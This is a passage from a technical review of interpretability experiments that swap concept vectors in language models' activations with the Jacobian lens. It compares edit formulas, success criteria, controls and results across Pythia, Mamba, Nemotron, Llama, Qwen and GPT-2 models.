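| (−2, 1), no edit | (−2, 1) | −2 | −0.4 |
| Projection transfer | (−1.2, −0.6) | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Sign-guarded transfer | (−2.8, 2.6) | −2.8 | 0.4 |
| Coordinate exchange | (−0.4, −2.2) | −0.4 | −2 |

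The extent can be negative even for a word that the model is about to say, because a word's rank depends on how its score compares with other words' scores, which can all be low together. If the J-lens vectors share a large common component, an activation that points away from it has a negative extent along nearly all of them, and the top word may just be the least negative.

The table also shows that when the two vectors have equal length, coordinate exchange swaps the extents along the source and the target. In the upper half, this raises the target's extent from 1.52 to 2. In the lower half, the target's extent is already the larger of the two, so the exchange lowers it from −0.4 to −2. The same happens with positive numbers. Starting from (1, 2), where the extent is 1 along the source and 2.2 along the target, the exchange lowers the target's extent to 1.

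This can matter even in a naming test, where the target starts outside the model's ten most likely words. That ranking is for the final output, but the edit covers every position in the prompt and many layers. At some earlier word, Brazil may be stronger than Canada, and exchange then strengthens Canada there.

The formulas' results differ more when the edit is repeated at successive layers. In Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, Wang and Reid edit 33 of the 64 layers. Suppose for simplicity that nothing else changes between edits. A second exchange would then swap the coordinates back. Projection transfer would bring the source extent closer to zero each time, so later edits would be smaller. Sign-guarded transfer would take a source extent of −2 to −2.8 and then −3.92, so later edits would be larger.

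Real blocks change the vector, so this account is not exact, but it is still a reason to expect exchange to be weak and sign-guarded transfer to be strong, sometimes too strong. Gurnee and colleagues describe some of their exchanges as "clamped", which may mean that they avoided the reversal by holding the swapped values fixed across layers.

### From 140 prompts to a few hundred trials

Wang and Reid's naming test used fourteen categories, the same number as the Claude study, with fifteen prompt variants in each. They used five variants per category to choose a format and the other ten for evaluation, which gave 140 prompts for each model.

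A typical prompt gives three answered questions (a fruit, Grape; an instrument, Drum; a bird, Finch) and then asks for a country. None of the prompts ask the model to think of anything. This format suits models that only continue text. Wang and Reid say that their "verbal report" is not a report about the model's internal state.

Each prompt was first checked without an edit. The model's top answer had to be a single token that named a member of the category in full, not a fragment such as "Viol", and it couldn't repeat one of the sample answers. Pythia passed on 107 prompts and Mamba-2 on 99, the fewest of the five models.

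For each prompt that passed, Wang and Reid considered up to ten targets from the same category and kept those that were single tokens with a clean rank above ten. Pythia's 399 trials come from only 107 prompts, so they aren't independent, and Wang and Reid group trials by prompt when they estimate uncertainty. They tested every formula on the same trials within a model, but the trials differ between models because each model's clean answers and vocabulary determine which trials are eligible.

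In one trial, Mamba-1 answers "Canada" to the prompt about fruit, instruments and birds, and ranks "Brazil" 20th. Projection transfer in the residual stream moves "Brazil" to 1st, while a random edit of the same size leaves "Canada" on top and "Brazil" 23rd. Coordinate exchange moves "Brazil" only to 16th, and the top answer becomes "France", apparently because the exchange weakened "Canada" without strengthening "Brazil" much.

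The results for all eligible trials follow the same pattern on most of the models. These are the numbers of targets that reached the top five when Wang and Reid edited only the residual stream:

| Model | Eligible trials | Projection transfer | Sign-guarded transfer | Coordinate exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 399 | 399 (100%) | 298 (75%) | 242 (61%) |
| Mamba-1, 2.8B | 446 | 446 (100%) | 417 (93%) | 87 (20%) |
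| Mamba-2, 2.7B | 335 | 44 (13%) | 291 (87%) | 120 (36%) |
| Mamba-3, 1.5B | 728 | 700 (96%) | 713 (98%) | 209 (29%) |
| Nemotron-3.5, 30B | 621 | 587 (95%) | 605 (97%) | 121 (19%) |

Random edits of the same size as the sign-guarded transfers and the exchanges almost never worked. Their best result was on Mamba-3, where they put the target in the top five in 20 of 728 trials. So the successes depend on the direction of the edit, not just on disturbing the model.

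The results for projection transfer also don't depend much on the lenient criterion. The target reached rank 1 in all 399 trials on Pythia and in 436 of 446 on Mamba-1. The results for exchange depend on it more, with successes on Mamba-1 dropping from 87 to 34 if the target has to rank first.

A transformer with 2.8 billion parameters can therefore score higher on naming than the 88 percent reported for Sonnet 4.5, although the prompts differ and we don't know which formula produced the 88 percent. Pythia did better than Sonnet if the formula was projection transfer, but much worse if it was coordinate exchange, for which Pythia's score is 61 percent.

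Within this group, size predicts very little. Mamba-3 is the smallest model and Mamba-2 has nearly twice as many parameters, yet projection transfer succeeds in 96 percent of trials on Mamba-3 and 13 percent on Mamba-2. A larger model doesn't necessarily do better with that formula either. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) reports 69 percent on Qwen3.6-27B, with fewer prompts and looser checks. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of size, because the models also differ in training, vocabulary and architecture, but they are evidence against the idea that small models resist the naming swap.

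### Why Mamba-2 is different

Projection transfer and sign-guarded transfer are the same edit whenever x·a is positive. The increase on Mamba-2 from 44 successes with projection transfer to 291 with sign-guarded transfer must therefore come from places where x·a is negative and projection transfer reverses the intended edit. Someone who tried only projection transfer would probably have wrongly concluded that Mamba-2's answers hardly depend on these directions.

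Wang and Reid offer part of an explanation. One coordinate of Mamba-2's residual stream, number 2107, is typically 128 times as large as the median coordinate. It also dominates the fitted lens's output, so many words' J-lens vectors share a large component. When two vectors are nearly parallel, their difference b − a is small, so a transfer barely moves the activation. The shared component could also explain the negative signs, for the reason given earlier.

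But projection transfer works well in Mamba-3, which has an even more extreme coordinate, at 172 times the median. Wang and Reid therefore suggest the geometry only as a possible cause.

In the paper's main comparison, sign-guarded transfer succeeds more often than exchange on all five models, though the margin on Pythia is uncertain (14 percentage points, with an interval from about 1 to 27). Projection transfer does better still on Pythia, where adding the sign guard reduces the number of successes by 101, and it also does slightly better on Mamba-1. For residual-stream edits, the sign guard makes transfer work on Mamba-2, changes little on Mamba-3 and Nemotron, and lowers success on Pythia, so it isn't a generally better way to compute a swap.

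The formulas also make edits of different sizes, which Wang and Reid did not equalise, so sign-guarded transfer may beat exchange partly because its edits are larger.

### Edits to the recurrent state

Editing only the recurrent state is a harder test, and edits made with projection transfer mostly fail it. In the Canada trial, the state edit moves "Brazil" from rank 20 to rank 16, and "France" ranks first. Editing the residual stream puts "Brazil" first, with or without the state edit. Across all 446 Mamba-1 trials, the state edit succeeds in 32, and the residual edit also succeeds in each of those.

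Sign-guarded transfer gives a very different impression:

| Model | Eligible trials | Projection transfer | Sign-guarded transfer | Coordinate exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 446 | 32 (7%) | 290 (65%) | 31 (7%) |
| Mamba-2 | 335 | 0 | 258 (77%) | 1 (under 1%) |
| Mamba-3 | 728 | 115 (16%) | 662 (91%) | 7 (1%) |
| Nemotron-3.5 | 621 | 7 (1%) | 489 (79%) | 0 |

The sign-guarded results show that the state can have a lot of influence on which word the model names, even though it seems to have almost none with projection transfer or exchange. A failed swap is therefore weak evidence that a representation doesn't matter, even after hundreds of trials.

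Wang and Reid tested whether limited numerical precision explained why exchange succeeded only once on Mamba-2. The source and target vectors in the state are often so nearly parallel that ordinary precision would have treated them as one direction in 20 to 38 percent of cases. They computed the pseudoinverse at higher precision, and exchange still succeeded only once.

Two further controls on Mamba-2 help separate the direction of the sign-guarded edit from its size. When Wang and Reid reversed the direction, no target reached the top five, and the target's rank got worse in all 335 trials. When they kept the direction but capped the edit at a size typical of projection transfer, successes fell from 258 (77 percent) to 49, although the target's rank still improved in 332 trials. Direction clearly matters, but most of the top-five successes depend on the edit's larger size. Counting only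 top-five successes misses most of the rank improvements from the smaller edit.

Editing the residual stream and the state together can overshoot. The combined sign-guarded edit is the most successful edit on Mamba-2 (333 of 335 trials) and Nemotron (621 of 621), but on Mamba-3 it does worse than the residual edit alone, with 677 successes against 713. The Canada trial on Mamba-1 is an extreme case. Sign-guarded transfer brings "Brazil" to rank 1 through the residual stream and to rank 2 through the state, but with both edits together "Brazil" falls to rank 11,560 and the model's top output is the fragment "b". This fits Lin and Chanin's remark that swaps on small models are easy to overdo.

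It is also unclear whether Mamba-2 normally relies on these directions in its state. Wang and Reid removed up to ten of the most active directions at each position, throughout the middle half of the model, on questions it had answered correctly. All 37 answers stayed correct. A large push along a direction in the state can change what the model names, but the model didn't need the directions identified by the lens to answer these questions. The questions weren't naming prompts, so the test doesn't settle whether naming depends on the state.

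### Saying the concept instead of the answer

Wang and Reid also gave the models 90 two-hop prompts, which ask for a fact about the edited concept rather than the concept itself. One prompt asks for Einstein's first name without naming him. After a swap to Newton, the model should answer "Isaac", but with sign-guarded transfer in both the residual stream and the state, all three Mamba models and Nemotron answered "Newton".

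This was the most common outcome of sign-guarded edits on four of the five models. The table shows how often, out of 90 trials, the model gave the answer that follows from the new concept and how often it named the new concept itself. The edit changes only the residual stream in Pythia, but also changes the state in the other models.

| Model | Correct without an edit | Projection transfer: answer / concept | Sign-guarded transfer: answer / concept | Coordinate exchange: answer / concept |
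|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 19 | 9 / 34 | 2 / 72 | 5 / 3 |
| Mamba-1 | 20 | 11 / 12 | 4 / 55 | 6 / 1 |
| Mamba-2 | 25 | 1 / 3 | 6 / 37 | 7 / 2 |
| Mamba-3 | 27 | 14 / 21 | 0 / 74 | 6 / 2 |
| Nemotron-3.5 | 49 | 31 / 5 | 1 / 73 | 15 / 1 |

On Pythia, 72 of the 85 failed exchanges keep the first token of the unedited output, so the edit seems to have had too little effect. Sign-guarded edits have a large effect, but they make the model output the concept's own name.

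Gurnee and colleagues got the answer that follows from the new concept in 54 to 70 percent of trials with Claude models. None of the small models comes near that rate, partly because of their more limited knowledge. Pythia answers only 19 of the 90 prompts correctly without any edit.

It is fairer to count only the prompts that each model answered correctly before the swap. On those, projection transfer produces the new answer in 6 of 19 trials on Pythia, 6 of 20 on Mamba-1, none of 25 on Mamba-2 and 11 of 27 on Mamba-3. On Nemotron it does so in 29 of 49, or 59 percent, which is within the range of the Claude models. These samples are small, and a model that knows the original answer may still not know the new one. Even so, there seems to be a real difference between the small models and the larger ones. The naming test doesn't show it, because Pythia with projection transfer does better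 on that test than Nemotron.

Pythia's low score is probably not due to a poor lens, because its J-lens recovers unstated concepts better than the logit lens and the tuned lens on all six sets of prompts that Wang and Reid tried. Nemotron's residual J-lens beats the logit lens on only one of the six, but swaps along its directions redirect the most answers. How well a lens reads a model is evidently a poor predictor of how well its directions will edit that model.

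The two-hop outputs help show whether naming a swapped answer should count as a report. When a model names "Brazil" after an edit, the answer could reflect an earlier choice, or the edit could only have made that word more likely. After the same kind of edit, a model outputs "Newton" when asked for a first name, although "Newton" isn't a possible answer. This favours the second explanation. If the edit only promotes a word that happens to be an acceptable reply in the naming test, a model could pass that test perfectly without any access to its own states.

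The plain account doesn't easily explain one result. With projection transfer in both the residual stream and the state, the target becomes Mamba-1's top answer in 442 of 446 naming trials, but the model outputs the swapped-in concept in only 12 of 90 two-hop trials. So this edit doesn't force the word out regardless of the question. The model may take the question into account. The original concept may also be only weakly present in a two-hop prompt, which would make the projection-transfer edit small, or "Brazil" may need less help when the prompt has just asked for a country than "Newton" does when it has asked for a first name.

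Wang and Reid did not save the probability of the swapped-in concept before and after the edit, which is needed to choose between these explanations. They also recorded only the beginning of each output, so some outputs might have continued from "Newton" to the right answer.

Small models sometimes use the new concept. When Wang and Reid applied sign-guarded transfer to Mamba-3's state alone, the model gave the expected answer in 16 of 90 trials, 15 of them new. One prompt is about an elephant's nose, and after a swap to a snake the model correctly answered "tongue". When they also edited the residual stream, the answer became "snake". This combined edit lost all 16 expected answers, 11 of which became the new concept's name. In Mamba-3's naming trials, the same edit puts the target in the top five 93 percent of the time. An edit can be bad at making a small model reason with a concept, perhaps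 because it is so good at making the model say the concept's name.

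## Five models from 8 to 70 billion parameters: which rank counts as success

The J-lens has no vector for a concept like "black hole", which takes two tokens to write. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) built vectors for such concepts and swapped them in five open models. Two are Llama models (Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B), two are Qwen models (Qwen3-14B and Qwen3.6-27B), and the fifth is Gemma-3-12B. Each name ends with the number of parameters in billions, so only Llama-3.1-8B is small in the sense used here. The researchers scored the swaps by whether an answer was among the ten most likely, which is a looser rule than the top-five rule in the naming tests.

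### A vector for "black hole"

Adding the vectors for "black" and "hole" works poorly because "hole black" would give the same result. Gong and colleagues instead ran the model on the whole phrase and recorded its state shortly afterwards. They put each concept into the same text, an instruction to remember it followed by the statement that Paris is the capital of France. Only the concept varies, so differences between the model's states during the Paris sentence should come from the concept.

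They recorded the residual stream at several positions in that sentence, at one late layer (layer 27 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B), and combined the positions:

v_C = Σ α_t · (h_t(C) − μ_t)

Here h_t(C) is the state at position t after the model has read concept C, and μ_t is the average state at that position over 300 one-token words. Subtracting μ_t removes what the sentence about Paris contributes. The weights α_t sum to one. Gong and colleagues set them with the same 300 words, giving more weight to positions where the difference points in a similar direction to the word's J-lens vector. The new vectors are therefore not independent of the J-lens.

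To use the vector at another layer, they looked for a vector there with the same estimated effect on the final layer, according to the two layers' J-lens matrices. They penalized long vectors because the search could otherwise compensate for the lens's weak response to a direction by making the vector extremely long in that direction.

They tested the method on 500 other words that are normally one token, splitting each in two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port". The vector built from the fragments was closer to the original word's J-lens vector than to those of the other 499 words in 98.0 to 99.8 percent of cases, depending on the model. Averaging the two fragments' J-lens vectors achieved this in at most 66.8 percent of cases. "Black hole" itself can't be checked this way because it has no J-lens vector to compare with.

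### Swapping concepts in paired sentences

In response to one test sentence, the model should name the boundary around an object whose gravity is strong enough to trap light. It should infer that the object is a black hole and answer "event horizon". A partner sentence uses the same relation but implies a different concept. GPT-5.5 wrote the sentences to the researchers' specifications, and the researchers checked the ones they kept. Each of the 1,200 pairs can be swapped in both directions, which gives 2,400 trials per model.

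This is a two-hop test, since the scored answer follows from the new concept and isn't the concept's own name. The edit is

h′ = h − (h·c)c + β·d

where c and d are the source and target vectors, scaled to length one. The first change removes the source from the activation. The second adds the target in the amount β, which is how far the activation extends along d at the end of the partner sentence in a clean run, ignoring the sign.

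This differs from all three formulas that Wang and Reid compared, where the size of the edit depends on the activation being edited. In the new formula, a weak source doesn't make the addition weak, and the addition always goes towards the target. The researchers didn't tune β to get better results. But they edited several layers, and each layer adds β again, so the total can exceed the amount in the partner sentence.

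They removed the source only from the last 12 tokens of the prompt, and added the target at the last two to four tokens, one for each token in its name. Earlier tokens kept any information they had about the source, and later layers could still retrieve it.

Gong and colleagues then computed three scores. The first is the share of trials in which the new answer is in the top ten, and the second is the share in which the old answer is still there. The third is the clean swap, which requires the new answer to be in the top ten and the old one to be outside it. They also repeated the test adding the target without removing the source, removing the source without adding anything, and adding a random direction of matched strength. These are the results in percent:

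| Model | New answer in top ten | Old answer in top ten | Clean swap | Clean swap, add only | Clean swap, delete only | Clean swap, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.5 | 17.2 | 38.2 | 22.2 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48.0 | 11.8 | 44.2 | 31.8 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 48.6 | 16.2 | 41.9 | 24.8 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27.6 | 31.8 | 15.7 | 6.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 60.2 | 3.8 | 59.0 | 54.9 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

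The target vector matters, since random directions almost never produce a clean swap. Removing the source helps mainly by getting rid of the old answer. On Llama-3.1-8B, adding the target alone brings the new answer into the top ten in 39.6 percent of trials. Removing the source as well raises this only to 45.5 percent, but it lowers the old answer's share from 38.7 to 17.2 percent.

Removing the source vector without adding a replacement tests whether the model needed the original representation. On Llama-3.1-8B, the old answer stays in the top ten in 33.1 percent of these trials, compared with 89.6 percent after adding a random vector. The other models show a similar drop. So the models seem to depend on these directions, although removing the vector for an unrelated concept would have been a fairer comparison than adding a random one.

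The three scores can also be used to calculate how often neither answer is in the top ten, which Gong and colleagues don't list. On Llama-3.1-8B, both answers are in the top ten in 7.3 percent of trials (45.5 minus 38.2) and the old one alone is in 9.9 percent, which leaves 44.6 percent with neither. The share with neither is 44.0 percent for Gemma, 41.9 for Qwen3-14B, 52.5 for Qwen3.6-27B and 37.2 for Llama-3.3-70B. In these trials the edit removed the old answer (or the model never had it) but didn't produce the new one. Some of the models may have named the new concept instead, as the Mamba models did when they answered "Newton" rather than "Isaac". The three scores can't show this, because they cover only the two answers.

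### Success doesn't rise steadily with size

The largest model has the highest clean-swap rate, but the second largest has by far the lowest. With 2,400 trials, sampling error should be only two or three points, which is too small to explain this. The three smaller models have similar rates. When Gong and colleagues repeated the test with the R-lens, a variant of the J-lens that traces effects back through the model differently, those three scored 43.8, 42.0 and 43.2 percent, so their order isn't stable. Qwen3.6-27B was again last, with 18.9 percent, and Llama-3.3-70B was again first, with 59.4 percent.

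Comparing the two Llama models or the two Qwen models doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the models in each pair also belong to different releases. Size appears to help a lot in the Llama pair, but the Qwen pair suggests the opposite.

Differences in knowledge don't seem to explain this. After a random edit, which should do little, the old answer is in the top ten in 96.8 percent of trials on Qwen3.6-27B and 92.7 percent on Llama-3.3-70B. The problem on Qwen3.6-27B seems to be adding the new concept. Removing the source has about the same effect on both models, but adding the target alone brings the new answer into the top ten in only 20.1 percent of trials on Qwen3.6-27B, against 58.0 percent on Llama-3.3-70B. β may be too small on Qwen3.6-27B. If the model represents the concept mostly at earlier tokens, the final token of the partner sentence gives a low reading, which makes the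 edit weak.

The model isn't generally resistant to swaps. Wang and Reid cite their earlier work, which used projection transfer and different prompts, where the model gave the expected answer in 47 of 90 two-hop trials.

As with Pythia and Nemotron, the model with better readouts didn't have better swaps. When Gong and colleagues put the right concept on the list of candidates, their J-lens method ranked it in the top ten for 98.8 percent of sentences on Qwen3-14B and 83.3 percent on Llama-3.3-70B, but swaps worked much better on Llama.

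It is also unclear what the successful swaps show. The vector for "black hole" comes from the model's state after reading the phrase, so it may already contain some information about "event horizon". Comparing it with random directions can't rule this out. Gurnee and colleagues addressed the same worry by asking several questions about one swapped country, but 1,912 of the 2,113 concepts in Gong and colleagues' test set occur in only one sentence. For most concepts, the data can't show whether the vector would also change the answer to a different question.

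### One invented trial under six criteria

In an invented example, a model gives "Canada" a probability of 0.70 in the clean run and "Brazil" a probability of 0.001, which puts "Brazil" at rank 14. After the swap, "Canada" has a probability of 0.40, "France" 0.20, "Italy" 0.12 and "Brazil" 0.08.

| Criterion | Result of the invented trial |
|---|---|
| Rank 1 | Failure, because "Canada" is still first |
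| Top five | Success, at rank 4 |
| Top ten | Success |
| Clean swap | Failure, because "Canada" is still in the top ten |
| Change in rank (over many trials, the median) | Up 10 places |
| Change in log-probability | Up 4.4, an 80-fold increase in probability |

The swap had a large effect on "Brazil", but the model's most likely answer is still "Canada". If the model picks words at random according to their probabilities, it will output "Brazil" about one time in twelve. If it always picks the most likely word, it will never output "Brazil".

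A trial can meet the rank 1 criterion or the clean-swap criterion without meeting the other, so the clean swap isn't just a stricter form of rank 1. Suppose instead that Brazil ends up with 0.55 and Canada with 0.30. The model now outputs "Brazil", but the trial isn't a clean swap because "Canada" is second. If France ends up first, Brazil sixth and Canada twelfth, the trial is a clean swap, but the model outputs "France".

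The clean swap usefully excludes trials in which the new answer merely joins the old one. This happens often with the Template Lens, an older method by Gurnee and colleagues that prepares vectors for a fixed list of concepts. When Gong and colleagues ran the same test with it on Llama-3.1-8B, the new answer reached the top ten in 27.9 percent of trials, but only 7.2 percent of trials were clean swaps. On Qwen3-14B, the figures were 14.8 and 2.1 percent. Reporting only the top-ten score would make the Template Lens look several times as effective at replacing answers as it is.

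Changes in log-probability record small effects that don't move a word past any threshold. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures and, where they disagree, trusting the logit difference most. In a swap, this is the target's logit minus the source's, which equals the difference between their log-probabilities. In the invented trial it rises from −6.6 to −1.6 but stays negative, so "Canada" is still ahead.

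They think the choice matters less when researchers are confirming a specific hypothesis, since all the measures should then agree. The measures have disagreed in earlier work on patching. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* patched GPT-2 XL to find where it recalls facts, and the effect at the last token of the subject looked much larger when measured by probability than by logit difference.

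*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) compares logit difference with the share of predictions that a patch flips. The task is to choose between two names, and before the patch the correct name leads by about 3.5 logits on average, or odds of 33 to 1. A patch that cut this lead to 0.5 would remove 86 percent of it without changing the prediction. The paper argues that logit difference better reflects how well a patch worked. That is reasonable for measuring how much a representation contributes, but a person reading the model's output would see no change from such a patch.

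The logit difference can also mislead in a swap, because it rises when the source falls, even if the target does not change. That probably happened in many of Gong and colleagues' deletion trials, where the old answer dropped out of the top ten but the new one rarely entered it. So it is better to report the target's change in log-probability as well.

Rank 1 is the right criterion for whether the stated answer follows the swap, provided that the model always picks its most likely token and the answer is one token long. If the answer is longer, researchers have to read the whole output, because a high rank for "event" doesn't guarantee that the model will write "event horizon". With random sampling, the relevant number is the probability of the answer.

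Gong and colleagues give no rank-1 rates for their swaps, so their results can't show how often a model would state the new answer. Their top-ten rates do set upper limits, because any answer ranked first is also in the top ten. With J-lens vectors, the rank-1 rate is at most 45.5 percent on Llama-3.1-8B and 60.2 percent on Llama-3.3-70B. The Claude models put the new answer first in 54 to 70 percent of two-hop trials, so the rate for Llama-3.1-8B is lower even if every top-ten answer ranked first. The comparison is rough because the concepts and edits were different, and the sentences may have been harder.

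With any sharp threshold, a small change can also flip the result of an individual trial. Wang and Reid mention a Mamba-3 trial, close to the top-five boundary, that gave a different result when they reran it.

### Where the target starts

A top-five or top-ten score means little without the target's clean rank. A target that starts at rank 4 is a top-five success before any edit, and one that starts at rank 6 needs to pass only one word. A minimum starting rank excludes these cases if it lies outside the range that counts as success, preferably some way outside.

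Gurnee and colleagues excluded the ten most likely words as targets in their naming test, so every target had to pass at least six others to reach the top five. Gong and colleagues describe no such rule, so an answer that was already eighth in the clean run would count towards their first score if it stayed there. With random edits, the new answer is in the top ten in only 1.7 to 4.8 percent of trials, which suggests that this rarely matters.

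A minimum starting rank doesn't make the remaining trials comparable. A target that starts at rank 11 might need only a small increase in its logit to reach the top five, while one at rank 2,000 probably needs a very large one. If a swap moves the first target to rank 5 and the second to rank 6, only the first counts as a success, although the swap did far more to the second. Median changes in rank give too much weight to large moves far down the ranking. A move from 2,000 to 900 counts as 1,100 places and a move from 11 to 1 as only ten, but the second changes what the model says.

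Differences in starting rank could produce a false effect of model size. If a large model ranks most countries just below its first choice and a small one spreads them across the vocabulary, the same increase in logits will produce more successes in the large model. Common words also tend to start higher than rare ones, whatever the prompt. A single success rate hides these differences, so researchers should at least report the distribution of starting ranks, and preferably separate rates for, say, ranks 11 to 100 and 101 to 2,000. Gurnee and colleagues' success rate of 88 percent doesn't show how far each target moved, but their plot of target ranks before and after the swap does.

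### What random edits rule out

Any large edit disturbs a model and may spread its probability over more words, so some targets may rise for reasons unrelated to the concept that the researchers added. To estimate how often this happens, the researchers also made random edits of the same size. On Llama-3.1-8B, the new answer reaches the top ten in 39.6 percent of add-only trials and in 3.6 percent of trials with random directions, so the disturbance alone explains few of the successes.

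The random edit has to match the swap in size, since a small random edit would do little and make any swap look good. Gong and colleagues gave the random direction the same β as the target vector but removed nothing, so their random trials control for the addition but not for the full swap. In their main naming comparison, Wang and Reid ran three random edits for each swap and matched the size at every place they edited.

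Even a well-matched random edit is a weak control, because a random direction in a space of several thousand dimensions overlaps very little with any particular concept and may have little effect on the model's output. A harder test would add the vector for a third concept of the same kind and still score the original target. If adding the vector for Japan also brought "Brazil" into the top five, the swap would be promoting countries in general.

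## GPT-2 and Qwen3 from 124 million to 1.7 billion parameters: where swaps begin to work

In July 2026 an independent researcher tried two-hop swaps on five models smaller than almost all of those discussed so far. In the two GPT-2 models, replacing the unstated concept never produced the answer that follows from the new one, but in the three Qwen3 models it did in 38 to 49 percent of trials. The researcher concluded that some small models have a workspace, that modern training rather than size determines which ones do, and that none of them can report what it contains.

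The write-up is informal and unreviewed, but the researcher wrote down the tests and pass marks before most of the data existed and logged later deviations from the plan. The swap results for Qwen3 look solid. The conclusion about model size is weaker, and the conclusion about verbal reports is based on a test that didn't involve a swap.

### Five models and 90 prompts

The comparison includes two GPT-2 models from 2019, small (124 million parameters) and medium (355 million), and three Qwen3 models from 2025. Two of the Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, are instruction-tuned, meaning they were trained to follow requests after pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. The third, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, is the 1.7-billion-parameter model without instruction tuning.

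The researcher fitted a separate J-lens to each model on the same 100 Wikipedia texts, using Anthropic's unmodified code. Anthropic used ten times as many texts for Claude, but *jacobian-lens*, the code's documentation, describes about 100 as usable. A lens fitted on only the first 65 texts gave almost the same results as one fitted on all 100.

Each model then answered 90 two-hop prompts. When a model answered correctly without a swap, the researcher swapped the intermediate concept and checked the rank of the answer implied by the new concept. A separate naming test had 14 prompts, matching the number of categories in the original test on Claude. The bracketed ranges in the table are 95 percent Wilson intervals computed from the counts.

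| Model | Two-hop prompts answered correctly | New answer at rank 1 | New answer in top five | Valid names, of 14 | Valid and readable beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M | 7 of 90 | 0 of 7 (0–35%) | 0 of 7 (0–35%) | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-2, 355M | 15 of 90 | 0 of 15 (0–20%) | 0 of 15 (0–20%) | 12 | 1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 8 of 90 | 3 of 8 (14–69%) | 6 of 8 (41–93%) | 10 | 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 of 90 | 11 of 28 (24–58%) | 20 of 28 (53–85%) | 13 | 1 |
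| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 37 of 90 | 18 of 37 (33–64%) | 27 of 37 (57–85%) | 14 | 0 |

A Wilson interval is the range of underlying success rates that fit an observed count, even when that count is zero. With no successes in n trials, its upper limit is z²/(n + z²), where z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. The two GPT-2 models together had no successes in 22 trials, so the limit is 3.84/25.84, or about 15 percent. A true success rate above 15 percent is therefore unlikely, but swaps may still sometimes work on GPT-2.

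### Which differences survive

At rank 1, both 1.7-billion-parameter models are clearly above GPT-2, since their intervals start at 24 and 33 percent. Qwen3-0.6B is closer, with an interval that starts at 14 percent, just inside the GPT-2 range. However, if the two families were equally easy to swap, Fisher's exact test gives only a 1.4 percent chance that all three successes would fall in Qwen3-0.6B's eight trials. With the top-five criterion, none of the three models' intervals overlaps GPT-2's.

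Pooling the 22 trials assumes they are independent, but the two GPT-2 models may have answered some of the same prompts. Even without pooling, GPT-2 medium has an upper limit of 20 percent, which is below the results for both 1.7-billion-parameter models.

For Qwen3, the success rate depends heavily on the criterion. Across all 73 trials, the new answer was among the five most likely words in 53 but was the most likely in only 32.

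GPT-2 medium answered almost twice as many prompts correctly as Qwen3-0.6B, but none of its 15 swaps worked, while three of Qwen3-0.6B's eight did. Within GPT-2, the larger model was twice as accurate as the smaller one, but its swaps worked no more often. So accuracy on these prompts doesn't seem to be what makes a swap succeed. The comparison would be cleaner on identical prompts, but there was no prompt that all five models answered correctly, and the researcher says that a properly matched comparison is still to be done.

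The apparent trend across the Qwen3 models depends on the denominator. Among prompts that a model answered correctly, the rank 1 rate is nearly flat, at 38, 39 and 49 percent. As a share of all 90 prompts, the same successes come to 3, 12 and 20 percent, which looks like steady improvement. The first rate measures how often a swap redirects a chain of reasoning that the model can complete. The second also depends on how often the model can complete one, which improves between Qwen3-0.6B and the 1.7-billion-parameter models.

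*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports 60 percent at rank 1 for Sonnet 4.5, also on 90 two-hop prompts. That figure lies inside the interval for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, so the 37 trials on questions this model can answer are too few to show that it is harder to redirect than Claude.

### Size and generation change together

The data don't rule out size as the explanation, although the researcher says they do. The largest GPT-2 model has 355 million parameters and the smallest Qwen3 model has 600 million, so every model on which swaps failed is smaller than every model on which they worked. The table would look the same if swaps started to work at around half a billion parameters in every model family.

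Within Qwen3, nearly tripling the parameters left the rank 1 rate almost unchanged. This is weak evidence against a gradual effect of size, because the smaller model had only eight trials, and it is no evidence against a threshold. GPT-2 also has versions with 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters, which overlap with the Qwen3 range. Running the same test on those two would distinguish between the explanations, and it is an obvious thing to try because the researcher's whole project cost nothing in computing fees.

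If the larger GPT-2 models also fail, the cause could be the training data, the architecture or the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), all of which changed between 2019 and 2025. The researcher acknowledges that "modern pretraining" combines these changes and that comparing two model families can't separate their effects.

A third model family complicates the comparison slightly. Pythia-2.8B is older than Qwen3, but in Wang and Reid's experiments projection transfer produced the new answer in 6 of the 19 two-hop trials that Pythia had answered correctly before the swap, which is close to the rate for Qwen3-0.6B. However, Pythia-2.8B is much larger than either GPT-2 model. The July write-up also doesn't name its swap formula, and in Wang and Reid's tests the choice of formula often changed the results more than the choice of model did.

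### Qwen3-1.7B with and without instruction tuning

The two versions of Qwen3-1.7B allow a better comparison because they share an architecture, a tokenizer and all of their pretraining. The base version had the highest swap rate in the set, so the researcher infers that the workspace can't come from instruction tuning.

That inference holds because swaps worked in 18 of 37 trials on a model that never had instruction tuning, and it would hold even if the base model did no better than the tuned one. The stronger claim that tuning weakens the effect has little support. The base model's success rate was 9 percentage points higher than the tuned model's 11 of 28, but the interval runs from about 14 points in favour of the tuned model to 31 in favour of the base model. The two models were also scored on different sets of prompts, because they didn't answer all the same ones correctly. A comparison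 restricted to prompts that both answered correctly would be more sensitive.

Even the difference in two-hop accuracy, 37 correct answers against 28, could be chance. Grading might also explain part of it. Qwen may write "Strawberry" as "S" followed by the rest, and end-of-turn markers can leak into the output, so a simple string comparison marks some right answers wrong. The researcher fixed this by grading the first complete word and accepting it with or without a leading space.

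Gurnee and colleagues also compared a base model with its post-trained version, at a far larger scale. According to them, post-training changes what appears in J-space more than whether J-space exists. After post-training, the lens shows reactions that belong to the assistant character, such as concern about safety, while the model is still reading the user's message. The Qwen3 pair is consistent with this account, but swapping facts does not test the part about the assistant character.

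### No naming swap behind the claim about reports

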